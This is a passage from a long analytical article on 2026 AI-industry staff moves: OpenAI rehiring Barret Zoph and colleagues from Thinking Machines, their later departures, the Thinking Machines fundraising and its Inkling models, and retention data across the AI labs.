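The Verge first reported Zoph's exit on 19 June. Field wrote in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* that OpenAI had confirmed it, and that Zoph had said goodbye to his colleagues on Slack but had not commented publicly. Axios wrote that his departure "remains unexplained". At about the same time, Noam Shazeer, who had written the Switch Transformers paper with Zoph and Fedus, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI.

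Ten weeks later, on 26 August, Zoph announced that he would join Google DeepMind, which had absorbed his old group, Google Brain, as vice president of research. DeepMind was in the middle of a reorganisation. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had stepped aside earlier that month, and Google was moving some DeepMind teams into the main company, as Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat report.

The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* speculates that Google hired him to try to hold DeepMind's research together while the rest of the lab moved closer to products. Zoph and Google gave few details of his new job and did not name a team.

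Sources disagree about Zoph's last role at OpenAI. Field and Forlini both describe him as the head of enterprise sales, while Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat of Reuters write that he joined Google after serving as OpenAI's vice president of research. He held that title when he first left OpenAI in 2024, and The Next Web places it in that earlier period. The simplest explanation is that the Reuters journalists attached his old title to his second stay. He could also have moved back into research shortly before he left, but nobody has reported that. Simo's memo and Field's story, five months apart, both place him in enterprise sales, so that better describes his work in 2026.

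### Metz's move to Meta

An anonymous X account called Arfur Grok was the first to report that Metz had left OpenAI, on Friday 21 August. The next day it posted that he had joined Meta. Fried confirmed the move on 24 August through one unnamed source. Metz was to start that week at Meta Superintelligence Labs and report to Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Wang had come to Meta from Scale AI, which prepares training data, when Meta paid billions of dollars for a stake in the company.

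Neither OpenAI nor Meta has said what Metz worked on during his seven months at OpenAI or what he does at Meta. OpenAI did not comment on his departure.

Both managers above Metz, Zoph and Simo, had left their jobs by mid-July. If Metz had returned to OpenAI partly to keep working with Zoph, he lost that reason in June. But he stayed two more months and then chose a different employer from Zoph, though their moves became public within two days of each other. This counts slightly against the idea that Metz simply followed Zoph.

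### Schoenholz's position

No outlet appears to have reported what Schoenholz has done at OpenAI since January, or that he has left. He was probably still there in early December 2026, because a departure would likely have been noticed. People who track the AI labs watch researchers' online profiles closely, and one of them, Arfur Grok, noticed Metz's exit before any newspaper did. But Schoenholz is less well known than the other two and was not an official co-founder of Thinking Machines, so he could have changed jobs unnoticed.

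### Which departures have been explained?

Simo and Lightcap explained why they were leaving. Zoph and Metz did not.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph | June 2026 | None | Nobody |
| Simo | July 2026, from her full-time role | Illness | Simo |
| Lightcap | Announced in August 2026 | To "start something new" | Lightcap |
| Metz | August 2026 | None | Nobody |
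| Schoenholz | No departure reported | – | – |

Zoph's new post at Google suggests that he wanted to return to research, and the end of his sales job would be a natural time to do so. He may also have disliked the job, done badly at it or had a better offer. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

### Who stayed at Thinking Machines?

Soumith Chintala joined Thinking Machines in November 2025, two months before Murati made him chief technology officer, according to *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, an article in the technology newsletter Sources.

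More early staff left over the following months. The Next Web reports that about a third of the founding team had gone by August, and describes a "systematic raid" on that group by Meta. Lilian Weng, another official co-founder, went back to OpenAI. Murati and John Schulman are the only two of the six official co-founders with no reported departure.

*Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), a Russian business story from November, reports that Thinking Machines lost a third of its whole team. If the company had grown since its launch, that would be a much greater loss than a third of the founding team. The figure probably described the founding team originally, and the word "founding" was dropped along the way. A third of the 29 people in the launch announcement would be about ten.

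### The fundraising and the Nvidia deal

As of the latest reports, in November 2026, Thinking Machines had not raised the money it was seeking in January. The talks had begun about a year earlier. OODA Loop's *Murati’s Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value* describes them as early, with terms that could still change. The company wanted up to $5 billion for research, hiring and computing power, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. No investor is known to have agreed to the $50 billion valuation.

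Nvidia was the first investor to put more money into Thinking Machines after the January departures. It disclosed the investment on 10 March, but not the amount. The two companies also made a deal for one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Filling a data centre of that size with AI chips costs tens of billions of dollars, far more than Thinking Machines had ever raised, so the company would have to find most of the money later or pay as it used the chips.

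The next news of a funding round came on 3 September, when The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that Accel, one of the seed investors, might lead a round at a valuation of at least $40 billion, not counting the new money. The story first gave the size of the round as $1 billion or more. The Information later raised this to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia, but many other outlets had already repeated the lower figure. Dina traces the details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors.

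On 6 November, Business Insider reported that the talks were continuing, now to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to 孙 (2026), *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*, a Chinese technology news story. No outlet appears to have reported by early December that the round had closed.

The reported valuation is lower than the $50 billion reported in late 2025, but it is unclear by how much. The company would be worth $40 billion before raising $5 billion of new money and $45 billion afterwards. The fall is therefore 10% if the earlier figure included new money and 20% if it did not. Either way, the company would be worth more than three times its $12 billion seed-round valuation.

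Nvidia's part in the round makes the valuation harder to interpret. Thinking Machines would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's investment would come back as sales, and it can therefore afford to pay more for the shares than an ordinary investor. Accel has no such reason to pay more, so its willingness to lead the round is better evidence that investors still believe in the company.

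### Inkling

Murati had made few public appearances since leaving OpenAI. In June 2026 she previewed what Thinking Machines calls interaction models, which are meant to let people work with AI more naturally. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, calls this her first appearance in 18 months. Thinking Machines had planned a consumer voice assistant for 2026, and the preview seems to be the closest thing to it so far.

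Inkling followed on 15 July. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens, enough for several long books. It accepts images and sound as well as text, according to *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), published by Hugging Face, a website where developers download such models. Thinking Machines published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, including for business.

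Zoph had worked on mixtures of experts at Google, but the method is common enough that Thinking Machines could use it without him. The company also made some unusual choices. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher who compares the designs of language models, points to Inkling's short convolutions in every layer, which mix each token with its near neighbours. He also notes that Inkling learns its own way of tracking the distance between two tokens instead of using the standard method, RoPE.

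The company wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who quoted the statement, thought Inkling looked competitive with open models from China and welcomed a new American open model.

Thinking Machines also doesn't plan to make money from Inkling directly. Its revenue comes from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, according to Fortune (2026). Inkling gives those customers a good model to adapt. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explains that they can train it on their private data and run it on machines they control. Axios adds that later models may not be open.

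#### When did the company train it?

Sources reported in January that Thinking Machines had not been training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model built from scratch). If so, the company trained Inkling in the six months after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left.

A rough calculation shows that this is possible. Thinking Machines Lab gives the amount of pre-training data as 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations for each active parameter and each token:

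6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations

If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which is reasonable for a modern Nvidia chip, the run would take about 7.7 million chip-hours, or 32 days on 10,000 chips. Post-training and testing would take more time, but there was enough between January and July for all of it.

Collecting the data, writing the training software and testing designs on small models usually takes longer than the main training run. Some of that work for Inkling probably began in 2025, while the three were still at Thinking Machines, so they may have contributed more to the model than its release date suggests.

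### The second generation

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on 6 November. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points on an index that combines tests of knowledge work, programming, science and general ability. The previous small model, Inkling-Small, had scored 13. The highest-scoring open-weight model at the time, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. Thinking Machines planned to release Inkling 2 Small's weights a week later, which would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, based on the ranking on 6 November.

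Part of this improvement came from size. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, compared with 276 billion and 12 billion for its predecessor. 孙 reports that the company also improved its pre-training and reinforcement learning.

The model did best relative to its rivals on the work Tinker's customers want. It scored 67.5% on a test of financial tasks, against 62.9% for a comparable DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model scored higher on programming, with 28.5% to 25.4%. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both of its small models on transcripts of earnings calls to see how well they learned to analyse investments. The new model took 75 training steps to reach the level the old one reached in 200.

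In another of the company's tests, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Qwen model. It prepared data, wrote an evaluation, compared several approaches and corrected its mistakes during training. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and lowered the Qwen model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. Thinking Machines chose these tests, so they probably show Inkling 2 Small at its best, but the Artificial Analysis score comes from outside the company.

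### Did the January losses do lasting damage?

For some months, the departures probably made it harder for Thinking Machines to raise money, but there is little sign that they did lasting harm to its ability to build models.

The clearest direct effect was on staff. Lia Guy left for OpenAI within a day of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, and her move was very likely connected to theirs. The later exits are harder to attribute. Meta had been recruiting from Thinking Machines since the summer of 2025 and had hired Tulloch that October, so it would very likely have hired more people in 2026 anyway. Losing two co-founders may have made the others more open to offers, but nobody who left has said so publicly.

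The evidence on whether the departures hurt fundraising is mixed. The Decoder reported in January that they had rattled some of the company's investors, and a round that the company was already discussing in 2025 was still unfinished a year later. The lower valuation is also consistent with some harm. But the $50 billion figure came from early talks, when the company had one product and little revenue, and such figures often fall before anyone signs. Nvidia invested again within two months of the departures, which suggests that they did not deter every investor.

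Thinking Machines' products improved after January. With Zoph as chief technology officer, the company had released Tinker but no model of its own. Under Chintala, it released a large model within six months and a much better small one by November. These releases show that enough people who could train a large model had stayed. The company also improved its reinforcement learning without Zoph and Metz, who had both led post-training work at OpenAI. Zoph had not necessarily been holding the company back, since it had needed time to hire people and obtain chips, and he had been in a reduced role since July 2025.

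Inkling trailed the best models by a wide margin, mostly because Thinking Machines was already far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January, when it had no large model in training and much less money than they had. Inkling might still have been better if the three had stayed, since three more senior researchers would surely have helped.

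## What does the rehiring show about how OpenAI recruits?

The rehiring suggests that OpenAI draws on former staff, hires people who have worked together, can win researchers back from startups, and struggles to keep those it wins. Other cases from 2025 and 2026 support each of these points to some degree. But other AI companies recruit in much the same way, and former employees are probably a small part of OpenAI's hiring.

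| Recruits | Had worked at OpenAI before | Came with colleagues | Came from a startup | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uday Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton, July 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, xAI | Ruddarraju was still there in August 2026 |
| Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, August 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No, Meta | Not known |
| Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Thinking Machines | Zoph and Metz left within eight months |
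| Xi Yin, about May 2026 | No | No | No | Left after about five months |
| Noam Shazeer, June 2026 | No | No | No, Google | Too soon to judge |
| Lilian Weng, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, Thinking Machines | Too soon to judge |

### How many former employees come back?

Verma and Knight each returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta's new superintelligence group, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025), which cites Wired. Neither gave a public reason.

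The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, who had led work on GPT-4's reward model, threatened to leave Meta and signed paperwork to return to OpenAI, and that Meta responded by making him chief scientist. A Meta spokesman said that Zhao had held a leadership role in the group from the start. The Decoder points out that this does not contradict the report. If the report is true, the chance to return to OpenAI helped Zhao get a better job at Meta.

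Weng's return was almost as quick as the January rehiring. On 28 July 2026 she said she was stepping down from Thinking Machines because stress and overwork had made her ill. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* (2026). The Information reported that she would work on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. A company rarely settles a senior appointment in a day, so she and OpenAI had probably talked before she announced she was leaving.

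Lia Guy, who left Thinking Machines just after Zoph, brings the number of publicly named returning employees to seven in twelve months. Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart in The Information, puts the company's headcount at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. Even if the press missed nine out of ten returns, returning employees would be less than 2% of the staff.

OpenAI gets far more people from large technology companies. Google supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's hires over the last three years, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, a summary of a Business Insider analysis. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI.

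Google seems to depend much more than OpenAI on returning employees. It told CNBC in December 2025 that they made up about 20% of the AI software engineers it had hired that year. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. Google also has many more former employees to choose from, since it is much older and larger. It cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, when OpenAI had only about 1,000 employees. Zoph also returned to Google, joining DeepMind in August 2026.

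OpenAI rehires prominent former staff, but there is no evidence that it relies on them. The press is much more likely to report the return of a co-founder of ChatGPT's training team than the arrival of an engineer from Microsoft.

### Does OpenAI prefer to hire groups?

OpenAI had hired a group of three before. In December 2024 it recruited Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind to open an office in Zurich. The three had worked together on computer vision for years at DeepMind, and they all left OpenAI for Meta in June 2025. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), a list compiled by software, describes them as the entire Zurich office.

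In July 2025, OpenAI hired Ruddarraju and Dalton, two engineers who had worked together at xAI. It announced them alongside David Lau from Tesla and Angela Fan from Meta, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI hires Tesla, xAI, and Meta engineers*. Of the four, only the xAI pair is evidence that OpenAI hires colleagues together.

Colleagues who arrive together already know one another's strengths and can start work quickly, but they may also leave together, as the Zurich researchers did after about six months. In 2026 OpenAI lost another group to Meta: Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, who had run its Stargate data-centre project, according to the Chinese technology news story *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (智东西, 2026).

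Shazeer and Weng each came to OpenAI alone. Shazeer had written the Switch Transformers paper with Zoph at Google, but any plan to reunite them failed, because Shazeer announced his move on 17 June, two days before the press reported that Zoph was leaving.

OpenAI will therefore hire a group when one is available, but so will its competitors. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, the startup he had co-founded, and gave Google the right to use its technology. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) reports that he left again less than two years later.

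### Can it win people back from startups?

OpenAI has won people back from one startup, Thinking Machines. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Guy and Weng all came from there. When the company launched, the press named eight former OpenAI employees who had joined it, including Murati, and at least three of the eight have gone back.

Thinking Machines may have been unusually easy to hire from. Its co-founders had quarrelled, its product plans had been unclear, and Meta was recruiting its staff too. By May 2026 it had lost 13 of its 42 founding members, according to The Next Web.

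OpenAI did much worse when competing for engineers with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Fortune (2025) reported a finding by the venture capital firm SignalFire that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. OpenAI's larger size, which gave it more people to lose, can't plausibly explain all of that difference.

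Founders of AI startups also seem more willing to leave than earlier technology founders were. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) uses Weng as its main example and notes that Axios had suggested in October 2025 that investors do more to tie founders to their companies. Any large lab can benefit from this willingness to leave. Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, in 2025, and hired Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines three months before OpenAI rehired Zoph.

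### Does it struggle to keep the people it hires?

Meta hired several established researchers from OpenAI in the summer of 2025. On one Friday in June, it hired Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren, according to Fortune. Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, which worked on models that handle images and other inputs besides text.

Jerry Tworek, who had been at OpenAI for nearly seven years and had led much of its work on reasoning models, left in early January 2026. He said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there, so a higher offer from a rival does not explain his exit. OpenAI announced Zoph's return about a week later, but by Simo's account the rehiring had begun before Tworek left, so it was probably not a response to his exit.

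Several other recent recruits stayed about as briefly as Zoph and Metz:

- Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist, announced in early November 2026 that he was leaving. News of his hiring had come out in late May, according to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026).
- Chris Malone joined in March 2026 to run data-centre construction and had left by late August. A reorganisation had moved him from reporting to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to reporting to a vice president, writes 정 (2026), in *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나*.
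- Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer who had shared responsibility for sales with Zoph, left after eight months, according to 杨, in *OpenAI高管接连离职引担忧，总裁“灭火*.

None of these three had worked at OpenAI before, so short stays were not limited to returning employees. Brockman said in August that the exits were not very unusual and that each drew close scrutiny because OpenAI attracted so much attention. He had an obvious interest in saying this before a stock market listing, but he has a point, since journalists report when a well-known recruit leaves and rarely mention the thousands who stay.

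### Retention figures

Two companies have compiled figures on many employees at each lab, not only the well-known ones. SignalFire measured the share of recruits still at a lab two years after joining. Zeki Data, a British company, counted how many researchers and engineers each lab hired for every one who left.

| Compiler and measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
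| SignalFire, May 2025: still there after two years | 67% | 80% | 78% | 64% |
| Zeki Data, August 2026: arrivals per departure | 5.7 (2025) | 22 (2025) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |

#### SignalFire's figures

SignalFire (2025) used Beacon, its database of more than 650 million professionals. Each lab's figure covers people hired at least two years earlier, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). A two-year retention rate of 67% is equivalent to losing about 18% of recruits a year, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67. Anthropic's rate is equivalent to about 11% a year.

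These people had joined by about May 2023, and SignalFire published its figures just before Meta's hiring spree in the summer of 2025. The figures therefore don't measure how well OpenAI kept the people it hired after that. The database also depends on people updating their LinkedIn profiles, according to CTech, so it might miss a job at Meta that lasted only three weeks.

SignalFire (2026) gives no retention rates for individual labs, but reports that about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026), published the same month, uses SignalFire's data and again ranks Anthropic first among the labs, which it describes as consistent with the 2025 results.

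#### Zeki Data's figures

Zeki Data's figures are newer. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. Zeki included research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", a common job title at AI labs, but left out managers and executives. It would therefore not count Zoph's job in enterprise sales.

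The ratio of arrivals to departures depends on a company's growth as well as its ability to keep people. If two labs each lose 100 researchers, and one hires 200 while the other hires 570, their ratios are 2 and 5.7.

It is possible to correct roughly for this. Zeki Data found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. For every 1,000 people at the start of a year, the number who leave is

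1,000 × growth rate ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

This gives about 206 people for OpenAI (970 ÷ 4.7) and about 72 for Anthropic (1,520 ÷ 21). These numbers are rough, because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years while the ratios are for 2025, but they suggest that OpenAI lost researchers and engineers at nearly three times Anthropic's rate.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about twelve to one in the second quarter of 2023 to about two to one by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who had left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

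#### Less reliable figures

TalentProfile (2026), a recruitment website, gives OpenAI's average tenure as 16 months, but this is not good evidence that people leave quickly, because OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees to over 4,000 in roughly three years. If it had hired the other 3,000 at an even pace and none of them had left, their average tenure would still be only 18 months.

Lists of individual moves are even less reliable. Keenable's list has 41 moves between January 2025 and August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Another Keenable list, *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026), covers the same months but has only 25 moves, with OpenAI as the most common destination and Thinking Machines as its largest source. Which company appears to be winning therefore depends heavily on which moves the software happened to find.

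OpenAI is worse than Anthropic at keeping staff, but it looks no worse than Meta, and DeepMind's recent retention figures are also poor. Money may be part of the reason everywhere, since people who join for a large offer can leave for a larger one. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission.

### Do returning employees perform better or stay longer?

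None of these figures separate returning employees from other recruits, but researchers have studied the difference at ordinary companies.

In *Welcome Back?* (2021), John Arnold and colleagues used a large retail company's records of job performance and departures to compare managers who had left and returned with those promoted from within and those hired from outside. Returning managers performed about as well as they had before they left, while the other two groups improved more over time. Returning managers were also more likely to leave again, often for reasons similar to the first time.

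*In with the Old?* (2021), by JR Keller and colleagues, found a clearer advantage for returning employees. It followed about 2,000 of them and nearly 11,000 new hires at a large healthcare organisation over eight years. The returning employees performed better, especially in jobs that required a lot of internal coordination. The researchers attribute this to what returning employees already know about how the organisation works and whom to ask.

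The two results are compatible. Someone who knows an organisation can start faster, and newcomers can catch up as they learn. But neither study assigned people to groups at random. Companies usually choose whom to take back with a good idea of how those people will perform, so part of any advantage may come from that choice.

#### Do these findings apply to Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz?

The finding about coordination should apply to Zoph at least in part, since running enterprise sales meant working with many parts of OpenAI. But he left in September 2024, and by January 2026 the company had many more employees, a new head of research and a products division created after his departure. He had also never run enterprise sales before. Metz and Schoenholz probably benefited more if they returned to technical work like their old jobs, but OpenAI has not said what they worked on.

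The second exits of Zoph and Metz fit Arnold's finding that returning employees leave more often. At the rate implied by SignalFire's 67%, an ordinary OpenAI recruit has about a one in eight chance of leaving within eight months, so the chance that at least two out of three would leave is about 4%. This calculation assumes that the three decided independently and were as likely to leave as anyone else. Neither is safe to assume about close colleagues whom every large lab would like to hire, so the two exits are weak evidence that returning employees in particular are hard to keep.

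Retail managers and healthcare workers also differ from these researchers because they rarely receive offers worth millions of dollars and their knowledge goes out of date more slowly. Their employers can compare hundreds of people doing similar work, but nobody has a comparable score for a researcher whose main contribution in a year may be to stop one bad training run.

Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied a case closer to this one in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), which followed 1,052 star Wall Street analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars who changed employers generally performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for those who moved alone or went to a bank with weaker resources. This suggests that much of a star's performance depends on colleagues and the employer, even in a job that looks individual.

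On that evidence, OpenAI had good reason to hire the three together, and they had good reason to choose a well-resourced company whose methods they already knew. But the analysts who moved went on doing the same kind of work, whereas OpenAI put Zoph, who made his name in research and post-training, in charge of sales.

### Does one prominent move prompt others?

Axios's idea that one prominent move prompts others fits Thinking Machines best, because at least five people left it in a single week in January, too many to be a coincidence. If all five were among the 42 founding members, they made up more than a third of the 13 founders who had left by May.

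Metz and Schoenholz may have left with Zoph because they had the same complaints and the same recruiter, rather than because he left. The three had complained to Murati together, and OpenAI seems to have been negotiating with all of them before she fired Zoph. Guy and Ian O'Connell, whose exits emerged the next day, are more likely to have reacted to the news, though neither has said so.

The same problem arises at DeepMind. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that people who leave to start companies were "bringing some of their friends with them". But DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the main AlphaFold paper over the previous year, so they might have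 looked for new jobs even if Jumper had stayed.

Disorder at a company can also help its rivals recruit. In October 2024, after Murati, Zoph and Bob McGrew had left OpenAI, half a dozen recruiters and technology investors told Business Insider that OpenAI's power struggles and internal disputes made it easier for startups to hire its technical staff.

A departure may also affect colleagues slowly, by leaving them with more work. When Weng resigned in late July, she wrote that she had never been ill as often as in the previous seven months, or since about the turn of the year, according to The Next Web. Thinking Machines lost two more co-founders in mid-January and then hurried to finish Inkling with fewer senior people. Weng blamed stress and workload but did not mention the January exits, so it is only a guess that they added to her workload.

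There is less evidence that prominent hires attract others. Weng returned to OpenAI six months after Zoph did, but by then both Zoph and Simo, who had hired him, had left. The three researchers' return may have made OpenAI look more attractive for a while, but no later recruit appears to have named it as a reason for joining.
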